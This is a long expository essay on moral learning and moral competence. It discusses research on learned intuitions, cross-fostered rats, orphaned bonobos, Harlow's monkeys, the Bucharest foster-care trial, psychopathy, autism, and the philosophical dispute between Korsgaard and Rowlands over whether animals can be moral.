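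Some psychologists doubt that rewards and punishments could teach lasting moral behaviour unless the child understands them as messages. They see no reason why a girl whose father merely rewards her for sharing her toys would go on sharing when he has left. Heyes replies that rats and pigeons often keep doing what experimenters have rewarded long after the rewards stop, especially if the rewards were occasional. The father's praise is also occasional, because he isn't always there, and other people will praise her too. This might explain why a habit persists, but Heyes acknowledges that a habit of sharing toys is not yet a general norm about sharing.

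Heyes criticises Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues for treating moral learning as something children do mostly alone. They assume that adults seldom state moral principles to children, and she says they base this on a single study of two children. Her complaint also applies to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which can't succeed until somebody has measured how much information children receive. Before accepting that a principle is innate, she wants evidence that children's environments contain too little information to learn it, and that children's grasp of it varies with particular genes and not with their experience. Observing children at home would be slow and expensive, but without such observations neither side can say whether children hear too little to learn the principle.

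### Whether learned intuitions deserve trust

If people learn their moral intuitions from experience, those intuitions might be as reliable as a good doctor's hunches. Railton defends a view of this kind. He points out that learning does more than store past rewards. A resting rat's brain replays routes through a maze it has explored, and also pieces together short cuts it has never taken. He thinks people similarly imagine how an act would affect others, and sympathy lets them feel some of the result. They can therefore notice harms that their community ignores, without needing an innate moral faculty.

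In a 2014 paper, Railton illustrated this with an imaginary defence lawyer who has overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She follows an urge to drop her cool, careful manner and speak from the heart, and she wins. She couldn't say why she changed her approach, but years in court have taught her to read people. Railton thinks that people who condemned the brother and sister in Haidt's story may likewise have sensed, without being able to explain it, that the pair were taking a foolish risk with their relationship.

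Greene accepts that intuitions can be intelligent, but thinks people trust them far too much on the questions that divide them. He argues that a reliable intuition needs good data, meaning experience of similar cases, and good training, meaning feedback that rewards the right things. The lawyer's intuition had both. The intuition about the footbridge dilemma lacks good data. In ordinary life, violence against an innocent person nearly always makes things worse, so people learn to recoil from it. The dilemma stipulates that violence will produce the best result this time, but the feeling can't adjust. Greene compares someone who trusts this feeling to a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants and explains that it has a duty to press.

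Political disputes don't give people the kind of training that would make their moral intuitions reliable. A person who grows up among opponents of immigration wins approval for different reactions than a person who grows up among its supporters, and both may have learned very efficiently what pleases the people around them. Greene imagines Railton's lawyer facing a prosecutor who reads the jury even better than she does and plays on its racial prejudice until it convicts an innocent man. The prosecutor's intuitions are excellent in the sense that they get him what he wants.

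He adds that when intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. That is true of two people who contradict each other, but not of a whole population. If nine people in ten share a view and the tenth rejects it, perhaps only a tenth are wrong. Widespread disagreement is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that most people's intuitions are bad.

Railton had already said that biased or unrepresentative experience produces biased intuitions, and Greene calls their disagreement one of emphasis. They differ mainly in which questions they have in mind. A teacher who senses that a pupil is being bullied has probably seen many such cases and found out how they ended. The same teacher has had almost no feedback on his feelings about a law on embryo research, except from people who agree with him.

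Greene also draws the more ambitious conclusion that this account of learning supports consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of acts depends ultimately on their consequences alone. In his view, a person who judges an act wrong whatever its results is relying on a habitual value, while people arrive at consequentialism by applying planning to morality as a whole. But planning settles only how to reach goals, not which goals to have. A planner could aim at the greatest total happiness or aim never to kill anyone herself. Greene accepts that utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at happiness for everyone, also rests on basic claims about value. His argument gives good reason to distrust the horror people feel at pushing the man, but someone who distrusts it could still believe, on reflection, that the man has a right not to be pushed.

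## What care, company and loss do to moral development

Most theories of moral learning assume that a child lives among people who respond to her. In Blair's theory she learns from another person's distress, in Kochanska's from a parent she wants to please, and in Kleiman-Weiner's from watching her family's choices. To learn what happens when such company is missing or unusual, researchers have studied rats raised by another strain, bonobos whose mothers were killed, monkeys raised alone, and children who spent their first months or years in Romanian institutions. Early loss tends to make animals and children less responsive to others, but it seldom eliminates the response. It also does so much other damage that its effects on moral development are hard to isolate.

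### Necessary, sufficient or merely influential

The claim that children need a loving parent to become kind might mean that no child becomes kind without one. To test this, researchers have to look at children who never had a loving parent, and a single kind child among them would refute it. Finding that these children are less kind on average would not establish the claim, because many of them could still be kind. In that case, a loving parent would affect how kind children become but would not be necessary.

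The claim might instead mean that a loving parent is enough to make a child kind. Anderson's two patients with early brain damage came from stable homes and did not become kind, so good parents are not enough for every child. A more useful question is whether giving a deprived child a loving parent repairs the harm. To find out, researchers have to provide loving parents for some deprived children and not for others, preferably choosing at random.

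A condition may also affect only whom a creature cares about. Cross-fostering is a good way to study this possibility, because the young animal still gets a mother's care and differs from others mainly in the company it keeps.

### Rats raised by another strain

In the 2011 experiment, rats freed cagemates from a tube. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) varied both whom the free rat had lived with and who was in the tube. Every free rat was a white Sprague-Dawley male, and the trapped rat was either another white Sprague-Dawley male or a black-and-white Long-Evans. The pair spent an hour together each day for 12 days. If the free rat had not opened the tube after 40 minutes, an experimenter opened the door halfway. The researchers called a rat an opener if it opened the door at least three times, including on two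 consecutive days.

| Free rat's earlier company | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Own strain | Cagemate of own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Own strain | Stranger of own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Own strain | Stranger of other strain | 4 of 16 |
| A rat of the other strain | That same cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Two weeks with one rat of the other strain, then own strain | Stranger of other strain | 8 of 12 |
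| Other strain from birth | Stranger of own strain | 1 of 8 |
| Other strain from birth | Stranger of other strain | 5 of 8 |

Rats freed strangers of their own strain as readily as cagemates, so they did not need to know a rat to free it. They seldom freed strangers of another strain, Long-Evans, unless they had previously lived with a Long-Evans rat, and two weeks together was enough. Meeting Long-Evans rats during the test sessions did not have this effect, although the two animals could interact for the last 20 minutes of each session.

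In the fostering experiment, the researchers moved newborn Sprague-Dawley pups into Long-Evans litters. After about a week, before the pups' eyes had opened, they removed all but one of these pups from each litter. After weaning, they housed each fostered rat with a Long-Evans littermate. At two months, most fostered rats freed Long-Evans strangers but not strangers of their own strain, even though they presumably knew their own smell.

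Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues call this compelling evidence against an innate bias towards one's own kind, but "compelling" is too strong a word for a result from 16 rats. If six of them were going to become openers anyway and strain made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about one time in eight. The whole table is much more convincing. Across all its rows, 34 of 47 rats freed a rat of a strain they had lived with, compared with 5 of 24 that had not lived with the trapped rat's strain. The only fostered rat that freed one of its own strain was also the only one that had shared its litter with another Sprague-Dawley pup after its eyes opened, which fits the theory, though it is a single animal.

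The fostered rats were also more anxious. When left alone in an open arena, they spent 33 seconds of each minute in the corners, compared with 25 for other rats. Those that became openers took about eight days to start, compared with four or five for other rats. Ben-Ami Bartal's group acknowledge that they also needed a group of rats fostered within their own strain. Anxiety does not easily explain why the fostered rats freed one strain and not the other, but it may have made an unfamiliar kind of rat more alarming. A rat may therefore leave a strange-smelling animal in its tube out of fear rather than indifference to its distress.

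So the company a rat keeps determines which rats it helps. The experiment cannot show whether a rat raised without company would help at all, because every rat in it had a mother and a cagemate.

Living with a strain affects which rats a rat will help, but only at some ages. Breton, Eisner and colleagues (2022), in *Neural activation associated with outgroup helping in adolescent rats*, tested adolescents 32 days old. Six of eight regularly freed rats of a strain they had never lived with, while none of 16 adults did. This is the main evidence that young rats help both groups and adults favour their own. But only 4 of 13 adolescents regularly freed their own cagemates, compared with 6 of 8 adults, so adolescents were, if anything, more likely to free rats of the unfamiliar strain.

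Once the door was open, adolescents play-fought with freed cagemates but mostly sniffed the strangers, which suggests that they may have freed strangers to investigate a new kind of rat. Breton and colleagues accept this possibility, which would make the door-opening prosocial behaviour without concern. They also think that the adolescents with trapped cagemates wanted to free them but were worse at learning how, since these rats were very active around the tube. That is possible, but other adolescents of the same age learned to open the same door for strangers. If Breton and colleagues are right, something about the cagemate, perhaps the excitement it caused, must have interfered with learning.

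If adolescent rats do help more widely than adults do, sexual maturity might narrow their help later, or weeks of living only with their own strain might. The 2014 experiment slightly favours the second explanation, because adults that had lived with both strains still freed Long-Evans strangers. Testing fostered rats in adolescence and again in adulthood would show more directly what changes.

### Orphaned bonobos

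Lola ya Bonobo, a sanctuary near Kinshasa in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, takes in young bonobos captured for the meat and pet trades, usually by people who killed their mothers. Human carers look after the orphans until they join groups in forested enclosures. Some orphans have had young of their own there, so orphans and mother-reared bonobos live side by side.

Clay and de Waal (2013), in *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others*, compared the behavior of 36 of these bonobos after 346 conflicts with their behavior in matched calm periods. Bystanders often touched or embraced the victim, and mother-reared bystanders did so more than orphans. Only about an eighth of the mother-reared bystanders' comforting contacts went to their mothers, so they were not just running to them. But only six bystanders had grown up with their mothers, and all six were juveniles, an age at which bonobos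 console most anyway.

A longer project by Kordon, Webb and colleagues (2024), *Factors shaping socio-emotional trajectories in sanctuary-living bonobos*, partly separated the effects of age and upbringing. It used observations of 83 bonobos from five periods between 2011 and 2021. The analysis of consolation covered 45 orphans and 16 mother-reared bonobos aged up to 14. It left out contact between mothers, offspring and maternal siblings, because most orphans had no such relatives to comfort.

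Young mother-reared bonobos consoled most, but did so less as they grew up. Orphans consoled at a low, fairly constant rate. The model's estimates imply that a mother-reared female's odds of consoling a given victim fell by about 45 per cent with each standard deviation of age, while an orphan's hardly changed. The gap between the two groups was therefore wide among the young and had mostly closed among the oldest.

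Kordon and colleagues ask whether the orphans are impaired or only inhibited. They cite earlier work at the sanctuary, which found that juvenile orphans coped less well with their own distress. In *Young apes manage emotions like humans, study says* (2013), de Waal says that empathy lets apes take in another's distress without being overwhelmed by it, and he thinks trauma has hampered the orphans' emotional development. On this view, a young orphan is too upset by another's distress to offer comfort, as Ben was when he heard the howling in the nursery.

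Orphans may instead feel as much as other bonobos but avoid the risk of approaching a victim just after a fight. A juvenile whose mother is nearby has more protection. Kordon's group object that older orphans, who have had time to make friends, still consoled little. But older mother-reared bonobos consoled no more than older orphans did, so there may be no deficit to explain at that age. It would help to know whether young orphans console more when a protective adult is close by or when the aggressor has gone.

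Orphans did console others, so a mother's continuing care isn't necessary for consolation under either explanation. Most had also had a mother for at least their first two years. And they had suffered more than the loss of a mother. Many had probably watched people kill her, and most then went hungry, fell ill or were mistreated before the sanctuary found them.

Mother-reared bonobos consoled others more often than orphans did, but they were also more aggressive. A mother may give a young bonobo the confidence to involve itself with others, whether kindly or aggressively. Orphans also spent less time close to others in general, but a lack of friends does not fully explain why they consoled less, because the analysis allowed for how close each bystander was to the victim. The mothers of the mother-reared bonobos had themselves been orphans, yet their young consoled readily.

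Later company seems to make a large difference in other apes. Kordon and colleagues describe wild mountain gorillas that became better integrated into their groups after losing their mothers, and sanctuary chimpanzees whose early trauma had no detectable effect on their later social position. But former laboratory chimpanzees that had lost their mothers early and lived alone for over 20 years still groomed others less as adults. The animals compared differ in species, diet and much else, but the findings fit the idea that a good group can make up for much of what an orphan has lost.

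### Monkeys raised alone

The American psychologist Harry Harlow came closest to directly testing whether company is necessary. From the 1950s, he raised rhesus monkeys in varying degrees of isolation. Some had adequate food but spent their first six months without contact with any other monkey. When he put them with others of their age, they rocked, clutched themselves and hardly played, and more time with these normal companions did little to help.

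For some years Harlow thought the damage might be permanent. Then, in the early 1970s, he and Stephen Suomi placed four such monkeys with normally raised ones about three months younger. The younger monkeys clung to the isolates, whereas older ones might have attacked them, and later tried to play in simple ways. Over about six months, most of the isolates' strange behaviour disappeared and they began to play too.

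The recovery of Harlow and Suomi's isolated rhesus monkeys suggests that the species probably does not need company in the first six months to develop ordinary social behaviour. The monkeys do seem to need it at some point, and the kind matters, because an isolated monkey cannot learn much from a companion that frightens it. It is less clear how far the recovery extended to anything like morality. Harlow and Suomi recorded rocking, exploring, contact and play, but did not find out whether a recovered monkey would comfort a victim, or go hungry to avoid shocking another monkey, as Masserman's monkeys had done.

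### The Bucharest trial

Researchers could not deprive children as Harlow had deprived his monkeys, but Romania's overcrowded institutions had already deprived thousands. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes its design. The researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six institutions, after excluding those with conditions such as foetal alcohol syndrome. They drew names from a hat to assign half to foster families that the project had found and trained, and half to the usual care. Another 72 children who had always lived with their own families served as a comparison.

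Assigning children to placements at random matters because families and children usually influence where a child is placed. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, suggest that a callous child may exhaust her foster parents until the placement breaks down. In an ordinary survey, moving from home to home would then seem to cause callousness that had partly led to the moves.

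Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, assessed 95 of the trial's children at nearly 13, along with 50 children who had never lived in an institution. The children who had started life in institutions showed more callous-unemotional traits than those who had not. Among the boys in the trial, those randomly assigned to foster care showed fewer of these traits than those assigned to usual care.

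The researchers compared the children by the groups they were originally assigned to, wherever they later lived. This keeps the comparison fair but may understate how much good foster care did, because the project did not stop children in usual care from leaving institutions. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, the children had spent anywhere from 4 to 100 per cent of their lives in an institution.

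The groups were also small. If about half of the 95 children were boys, each group had only about two dozen boys. A statistically reliable benefit among boys but not among girls does not by itself show that the sexes differ, because chance could hide the same benefit in a small sample of girls.

Humphreys and colleagues then examined what about foster care had helped. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they filmed the children with their caregivers at 30 and 42 months. Caregivers' responsiveness to a child's distress statistically accounted for the lower callousness in boys, but their warmth did not. Perhaps boys learn that crying calls for a response if someone comes when they cry, and otherwise learn to ignore crying, first their own and then other people's. The result need not conflict with Kochanska's findings, because her measures of a good relationship included responsiveness as well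 as warmth.

However, the trial did not randomly assign boys to more or less responsive caregivers. Boys who still looked to adults for comfort may have been easier to comfort, and less callous to begin with. The trial is good evidence about foster care as a whole but much weaker evidence about any one part of it. A second trial could test responsiveness by training some foster parents to respond promptly to distress and giving others equally thorough training in something else.

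Pasalich and colleagues explain that callousness developed in response to neglect or abuse tends to go with anxiety, unlike the largely inherited kind. If the Bucharest boys' callousness developed this way, the callous boys should also tend to be anxious, and foster care would have helped by making it safe for them to keep feeling emotions.

### Adoption before and after six months

The English and Romanian Adoptees study has followed 165 children whom English families adopted from Romania in the early 1990s, and 52 children adopted within the United Kingdom who had not suffered severe early deprivation. The Romanian children left their institutions for good and, according to *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation*, were up to 43 months old when they arrived. Most had entered institutions in their first weeks, so their carers are unlikely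 to have given them up because of an obvious disability.

*The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports that Romanian adoptees who had spent less than six months in an institution were at no greater risk of later difficulties than the British adoptees. Nearly all the extra risk was among the 101 who had stayed longer. Of these, 26 developed quasi-autism, a pattern of behaviour with marked autistic features. Most, the other 75, did not, though some of them had other problems.

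One well-known problem was disinhibited social engagement, in which a child approaches strangers as readily as people she knows. Such a child does not seem to lack interest in people, which suggests that deprivation does not simply reduce sociability. Other problems appeared late. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* traces some of the adoptees' emotional problems in adulthood to early developmental difficulties that made it harder for them to find work and keep friends. A child who seems to have recovered at 11 may therefore have emotional problems at 22.

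The change at six months looks like the effect of a sensitive period, a stretch of development when an experience has a larger or more lasting effect than it would later. If harm simply built up with time, the risk should have risen steadily. But the change may also reflect a limit to how much deprivation a child can cope with at any age. The study can hardly separate the effect of age from that of time spent in an institution, because most of the children entered soon after birth, so those who left at an older age had also been there longer.

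Suppose Ioana spends her first year of life in an institution and Mihai spends his second year in one. If Ioana does worse, the timing matters, and if they do equally well, the length of stay probably matters more. Comparing many such pairs would be informative, provided the children who entered late had not already suffered at home.

The Bucharest trial does not settle the question either, because it randomized which children got foster families but not their age at placement. It does show that any sensitive period for callousness has not closed by six months, at least for boys, since foster care still helped children who were 22 months old on average when they were assigned. Among the rats, the experience that led them to help more widely did not have to come in infancy.

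### Moral harm or general harm

Institutions can deprive children of food, stimulation, attachment and playmates at the same time. A foster family provides all of these, so a trial of foster care cannot show which of them callous children had lacked. Animal experiments can help a little to separate these factors. Harlow's isolated monkeys had enough to eat, which shows that monkeys can develop badly from lack of company alone. The fostered rats had a mother, food and a cagemate, and fostering changed whom they helped.

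It is harder to tell whether deprivation affects moral development in particular. In the Bucharest trial, foster care had benefits well outside morality, including lower irritability at age 16 (*Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*). Among the adoptees, long deprivation was associated with attention problems that persisted into adulthood (*Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant*). The Bucharest research on associative learning found that early deprivation disrupts a child's ability to learn which things go together, and linked this to later depression and social problems.

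Any of these could make a child look callous. A boy who cannot keep his attention on another child's tears may seem not to care about them. A girl with quasi-autism may care but not show it in the expected way. And if Blair is right that children come to dislike hurting people by associating the act with the victim's distress, a child who learns all associations poorly will learn this one poorly too.

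The bonobos provide some evidence of a more specific effect. Kordon and colleagues cite experiments at the same sanctuary in which orphans did as well as mother-reared bonobos on a range of cognitive tasks. A general lack of intelligence is therefore unlikely to explain why the orphans console others less often, although fearfulness or an unsociable temperament still could.

The moral harm would be just as real if the impairment were general. If conscience and concern depend on attention, learning and control over one's own distress, then neglect harms them partly by damaging these abilities. But a general impairment would weaken the case that morality depends on a special faculty that only loving care can switch on. To test whether the impairment is general, researchers could give formerly institutionalised children the tasks psychologists use with other children, such as watching an adult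 lose a necklace or staying alone with forbidden toys, along with tests of attention and learning that do not involve other people. If these children showed less concern than others who did equally well on the tests of attention and learning, that would be evidence that deprivation had affected concern itself.

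## Whether moral competence requires feeling or reflection

Neglect may make a child care less about other people, but how much this reduces her moral competence depends on the role that caring plays in it. Some philosophers think nobody can be moral without feeling for others. Others think a moral agent must be able to step back from its feelings and ask whether they are good reasons to act, which would exclude apes and two-year-olds, however kind they are. Both are claims about what morality requires, so one clear exception would refute either.

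### The argument from psychopathy

The claim that morality needs feeling goes back to David Hume, who founded morality on sympathy. His opponents tend to follow Immanuel Kant, who founded it on reason. In the modern dispute, as May and Kumar (2018), in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, describe it, sentimentalists hold that emotion is essential to moral judgement, while rationalists hold that reasoning alone can produce it. Psychopaths look like good evidence for the sentimentalists:

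1. Psychopaths lack empathic feeling.
2. They lack moral competence.
3. The lack of feeling explains the lack of competence.
4. Therefore moral competence requires empathic feeling.

The first premise is roughly right, since psychopaths tend to react weakly to other people's distress. *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (Bollard, 2013) quotes one who compared hurting people to squashing a bug. The second premise is true of much of their conduct but doubtful as a claim about their judgement, because many can tell moral wrongs from conventional ones.

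There is a serious alternative to the third premise. In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2019), the philosopher Joshua May points out that psychopaths also reason badly. They are impulsive, pay poor attention and learn little from punishment, and they are often as reckless with their own interests as with other people's. The same problems with attention and reasoning may explain why they disregard their victims.

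Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. The premises would explain how psychopaths came to lack moral competence, but someone else with as little feeling might acquire it in another way.

### Kennett's counterexample

In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Kennett (2002) argued that some people are moral agents despite lacking empathy. Psychologists describe both psychopaths and autistic people as lacking empathy, yet many autistic people are conscientious. So, she argues, a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral. She thinks these autistic people have a "reverence for reason" that psychopaths lack, meaning a concern to find out what is right and do it. She concludes that their example supports Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's.

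One of Kennett's examples is Temple Grandin, an autistic woman who built up a mental library of scenes of how people behave and replayed them to predict what others would do. Another is Jim Sinclair, also autistic, who met someone sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but had to work out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett takes this as a case of acting from duty, without the help of empathy.

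Bollard objects that Kennett treats deficits in cognitive and affective empathy as one. Cognitive empathy is much like the perspective-taking that led Dan to fetch the blanket, while affective empathy is responding to another person's feelings with a fitting emotion. In an experiment by Marian Sigman and colleagues, parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer while playing with their children. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but those who did notice responded emotionally and comforted the parent as often as the other children. Perhaps the ones who noticed were just the most responsive, but a study by Isabel Dziobek and colleagues provides some evidence against this. Autistic people had trouble inferring feelings from photographs, but once the experimenters told them the right answers, their emotional reactions matched those of other people.

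Psychopaths show nearly the reverse of the autistic pattern. In a study by Blair's group, 25 psychopaths understood the mental states of characters in stories as well as 25 other people did. Psychopaths also have trouble detecting emotions, according to May, so their cognitive empathy may not be wholly intact, but their main difficulty seems to be that other people's feelings don't move them. Bollard describes the autistic difficulty in Sinclair's own words, as "not understanding rather than not caring".

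Some philosophers have drawn a much harsher conclusion than Kennett did from autistic people's supposed lack of empathy. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) describes Barnbaum's view that autistic people have no moral capacity, because a person must understand others to know what is good for them. But Grandin found another way to learn what people need, and Sinclair found out what the sobbing man needed.

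Concern differs from both kinds of ability this debate usually considers. Kennett defines empathy as imagining oneself in another's position and catching the emotion that results. Someone bad at this could still want the sobbing man to feel better, and someone good at it could want only to get away from him, as Ben did when he heard the howling at the nursery. So even if Sinclair had no empathy in Kennett's sense, a wish to comfort the man could explain the touch just as well as duty could. Bollard adds that Sinclair may have wanted to do what people normally do when someone cries, since many autistic people try hard to fit in. We can't tell from the story which motive Sinclair had.

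Bollard's reply removes Kennett's counterexample, and the comparison between autistic people and psychopaths now seems to favour the sentimentalists, because autistic people retain the feeling and are the more conscientious group. But the two groups differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much. A better counterexample would be someone who is scrupulous about other people's interests but neither shares their distress nor feels concern for them. Psychologists could look for such people by measuring both reactions in a large sample and examining the conduct of those who score lowest on both, controlling for impulsiveness.

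### Acquiring, using and acting on moral knowledge

The claim that morality needs feeling can mean that people need feeling to learn what is wrong, to judge that something is wrong, or to act on that judgement. These claims need different evidence, but the argument from psychopathy does not consistently distinguish them.

Prefrontal damage seems to leave people short of moral knowledge only when it occurs early in life, so the contrast between early and late damage is most relevant to moral learning. May and Kumar make a similar point about psychopaths, whose condition also begins in childhood. A lack of feeling may have disrupted the development of their moral judgement, but this would not show that a mature adult needs feeling to judge. The developmental evidence therefore gives some support to the claim that feeling helps children acquire moral knowledge, but not to the claim that feeling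 is necessary for acquiring it.

The cases of late damage count against the claim that adults need feeling to judge. A sentimentalist can correctly reply that these patients still have some emotions, but then the cases don't support the claim either. May also argues that emotion affects moral judgement in the way it affects other judgements. A video of Syrian refugees may persuade a viewer that her country should admit them, because compassion makes her attend to suffering she had overlooked. Surprise at an unexpected mathematical result can likewise make her check it and change her mind, but this doesn't show that mathematics is founded on surprise.

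Emotions can also follow from moral judgements. May cites research in which people felt little compassion for a student who missed classes to go away with friends, but readily felt it for one who missed them because of a car accident. Their compassion depended on first judging whether the student was to blame.

This is a good case against giving emotion a special role in moral judgement, but May accepts that feelings, if only faint ones, help people make inferences of every kind. If no one could reason without them, no one could make moral judgements without them either. A sentimentalist might also ask where moral reasoning starts, since a person can infer that an act is wrong because it causes needless pain only if she already takes needless pain to count against it. May would say that she learned this as she learned other things, while Hume would say that she first had to care about such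 pain. Writing together, May and Kumar are more cautious than May is alone, and conclude that it is still an open question how central emotion is.

The conduct of psychopaths and people with late injuries is much worse than their judgement, which fits best with the claim that people need feeling to act on their moral judgements. But a gap between judgement and conduct isn't by itself a sign that feeling is missing, because people with no unusual lack of feeling can also fail to act on their judgements. May and Kumar describe experiments by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which participants had to assign a pleasant task to themselves or a stranger. Many chose to toss a coin, but when they could toss it in private, around 90 per cent ended up with the pleasant task. They also rated their decision as more moral than those who took the task without tossing rated theirs.

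Kant thought a sense of duty could motivate people by itself, but he also thought sympathy could help. Bollard quotes his advice not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because the painful feelings they arouse may move us to act when the thought of duty would not. She suggests that feeling for others also helps people notice when they have a duty. Feeling is therefore very useful to a moral agent, but it is necessary only if nothing else can have the same effects. Grandin's methods suggest that something else sometimes can, at least in helping people notice.

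### "But should I?"

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who follows Kant, thinks a creature's ability to question its motives matters most. In *Fellow Creatures* (2004), she describes action as combining an incentive, which makes an act occur to the agent, with a principle, which determines how the agent responds. For example, a mouse's scurrying is an incentive to a cat whose principle is to chase small scurrying things. Another person's need is an incentive to someone whose principle is to help.

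A non-human animal's principles are its instincts, a word Korsgaard uses broadly enough to include what the animal learns. A puppy that learns from meeting a porcupine to see porcupines as things to avoid is showing intelligence. Korsgaard uses "rationality" for the further ability to be aware of one's own inclination as an inclination. A woman who notices that she wants to do something for a certain end can then ask whether she should. For Kant, answering means asking whether she could will everyone to act on the same principle. If she couldn't, she can refuse to act on it, however much she wants to.

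The argument about morality can be put like this:

1. A moral agent must be able to govern its conduct by the thought that it ought or ought not to do something.
2. To do this, it must be aware of what moves it and able to ask whether that is a good reason.
3. Other animals lack this awareness.
4. Therefore they are not moral agents and have no obligations.

*Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (Korsgaard, 2010) allows that animals can be kind, but distinguishes the content of a motive from its form. An ape and a woman may both want to help a friend, but only the woman can help because she thinks she ought to. A monkey that starves rather than shock its neighbour would not change Korsgaard's mind, because she holds that an animal can resist one instinct only when another is stronger. The monkey's horror at the shocks may just have outweighed its hunger.

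She accepts that the third premise is a factual claim and that some other species might turn out to be rational. She counts infants as rational beings whose reason is undeveloped, though she doesn't defend this in the lecture. Even if that is right, babies can't yet ask whether they should pull a brother's hair, so by the argument's own standard they can't yet act as moral agents. They become moral agents only as that ability develops.

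### Acting for a reason without examining it

The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that a creature can act for a moral reason without being able to examine it. Philosophers usually distinguish moral patients, whose interests count, from moral agents, who are responsible for what they do. In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, Rowlands (2012) adds moral subjects, who at least sometimes act for moral reasons. Pierce explains in *Can Animals Be Moral?*, a review of Rowlands's book, that every moral agent is a moral subject, but a moral subject need not be an agent. In IAI's *Animal Morality*, Rowlands calls it silly to hold animals responsible, as medieval courts did when they tried and executed them.

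Rowlands holds that animals respond to moral considerations through their emotions. *Caring animals and care ethics* (Wrage, 2022) illustrates this account with schadenfreude. Someone who enjoys another's suffering need not think the suffering is good, but the pleasure would be appropriate only if it were. In the same way, an ape that feels distress on a victim's behalf responds to the suffering as bad without thinking that it is bad. The ape must also be reliably sensitive to such features of a situation, so an isolated moment of distress wouldn't count.

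Rowlands also argues against the idea that reflection gives a creature control. Suppose a woman examines her wish to comfort a friend and approves of it. Her approval comes from other attitudes, perhaps ones her parents gave her. If the wish was outside her control because it arose in her, why would she control the approval, which arose in her too? Examining the approval would raise the same question about her new judgment.

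Reflection can give a person some control over her motives, though not complete control. If she notices that she comforts only friends who might do her a favour, she may decide to comfort her other friends too. She didn't choose all the values by which she judges herself, but a creature would be unable to correct such a pattern without the ability to notice it.

Tom Sorell also objects to Rowlands. In *Sorell vs Rowlands morality beyond humanity part 3*, he requires that the right kind of reason actually produce the behaviour, though he denies requiring animals to think in moral terms. Rowlands could accept this, but it is a demanding test. A rat that hates another rat's squeaking and a rat that minds the other's pain are both reliably moved by suffering, but only the second could be a moral subject. In IAI's *Can animals be moral*, Rowlands cites a monkey that refused for twelve days to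 shock its companion as part of the evidence for moral behaviour in animals, but the monkey's motive is just as uncertain.

Rowlands may also have trouble denying that animals who act morally are responsible for what they do. People often praise or blame someone according to the goodwill or ill will an act shows. If an ape really acts from concern, it shows goodwill, so it seems odd to say that it deserves no credit. He could allow that responsibility comes in degrees, as when parents praise a two-year-old for sharing but don't think her liable for a window she breaks.

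The dispute is partly about words. Fitzpatrick, in *Animal Morality*, observes that the two sides disagree little about what animals can do and mostly about what should be called morality. He recommends asking which psychological mechanisms a species has. The answer would settle much of the argument between Korsgaard and Rowlands, since she can agree that animals have feelings for others and he agrees that they are not responsible. It would not settle whether creatures without reflection can deserve any credit for what they do.

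### A consoling ape and a comforting child

Suppose Clara, the girl who patted the boy with the trapped finger, is two years old, and a young bonobo puts its arm round another that has just lost a fight. By Rowlands's standard, each is a moral subject if moved to act by the suffering of the one they comfort. The evidence is better for children like Clara, because toddlers showed concern for the woman who lost her necklace even though she didn't look upset. It is harder to rule out that bonobos console for other reasons, such as to calm themselves.

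Neither is likely to ask whether comforting is the right thing to do. Some toddlers come a little closer when they look at forbidden toys, say "no touch" and turn away. They may be holding back because they think they mustn't touch the toys, or they may only be repeating what their mothers say. A three-year-old who tells a puppet that it mustn't do something is applying a standard to someone else, and questioning her own motives is a further step. The ability Korsgaard describes therefore probably develops gradually, and it may apply to some rules before others.

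An adult who hugs a crying child seldom reflects first. Wrage thinks it odd to make reflection the test of moral care when so much good care happens without it and pausing to deliberate can even spoil the act. This is an objection to the view that carers must reflect each time. Korsgaard's argument requires only that they be able to reflect, and that ability can matter on the few occasions when someone needs it.

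Wrage also points out that the recipient of care can correct it. If the boy pulls his arm away, Clara learns that he doesn't want to be patted, and a bonobo could learn the same from a victim that moved off. But Clara can't learn anything from the boy's reaction about the children she has passed over. Suppose that at six she comforts her friends and ignores a new girl who is crying. Her teacher can ask what difference it makes that the girl is new, and Clara may realise that her reason for comforting her friends applies to the girl as well. Clara can also ask herself that question, which, so far as anyone knows, a bonobo that consoles mainly its companions can't do. But if she had never cared about her friends' distress, she might not see why the question mattered.
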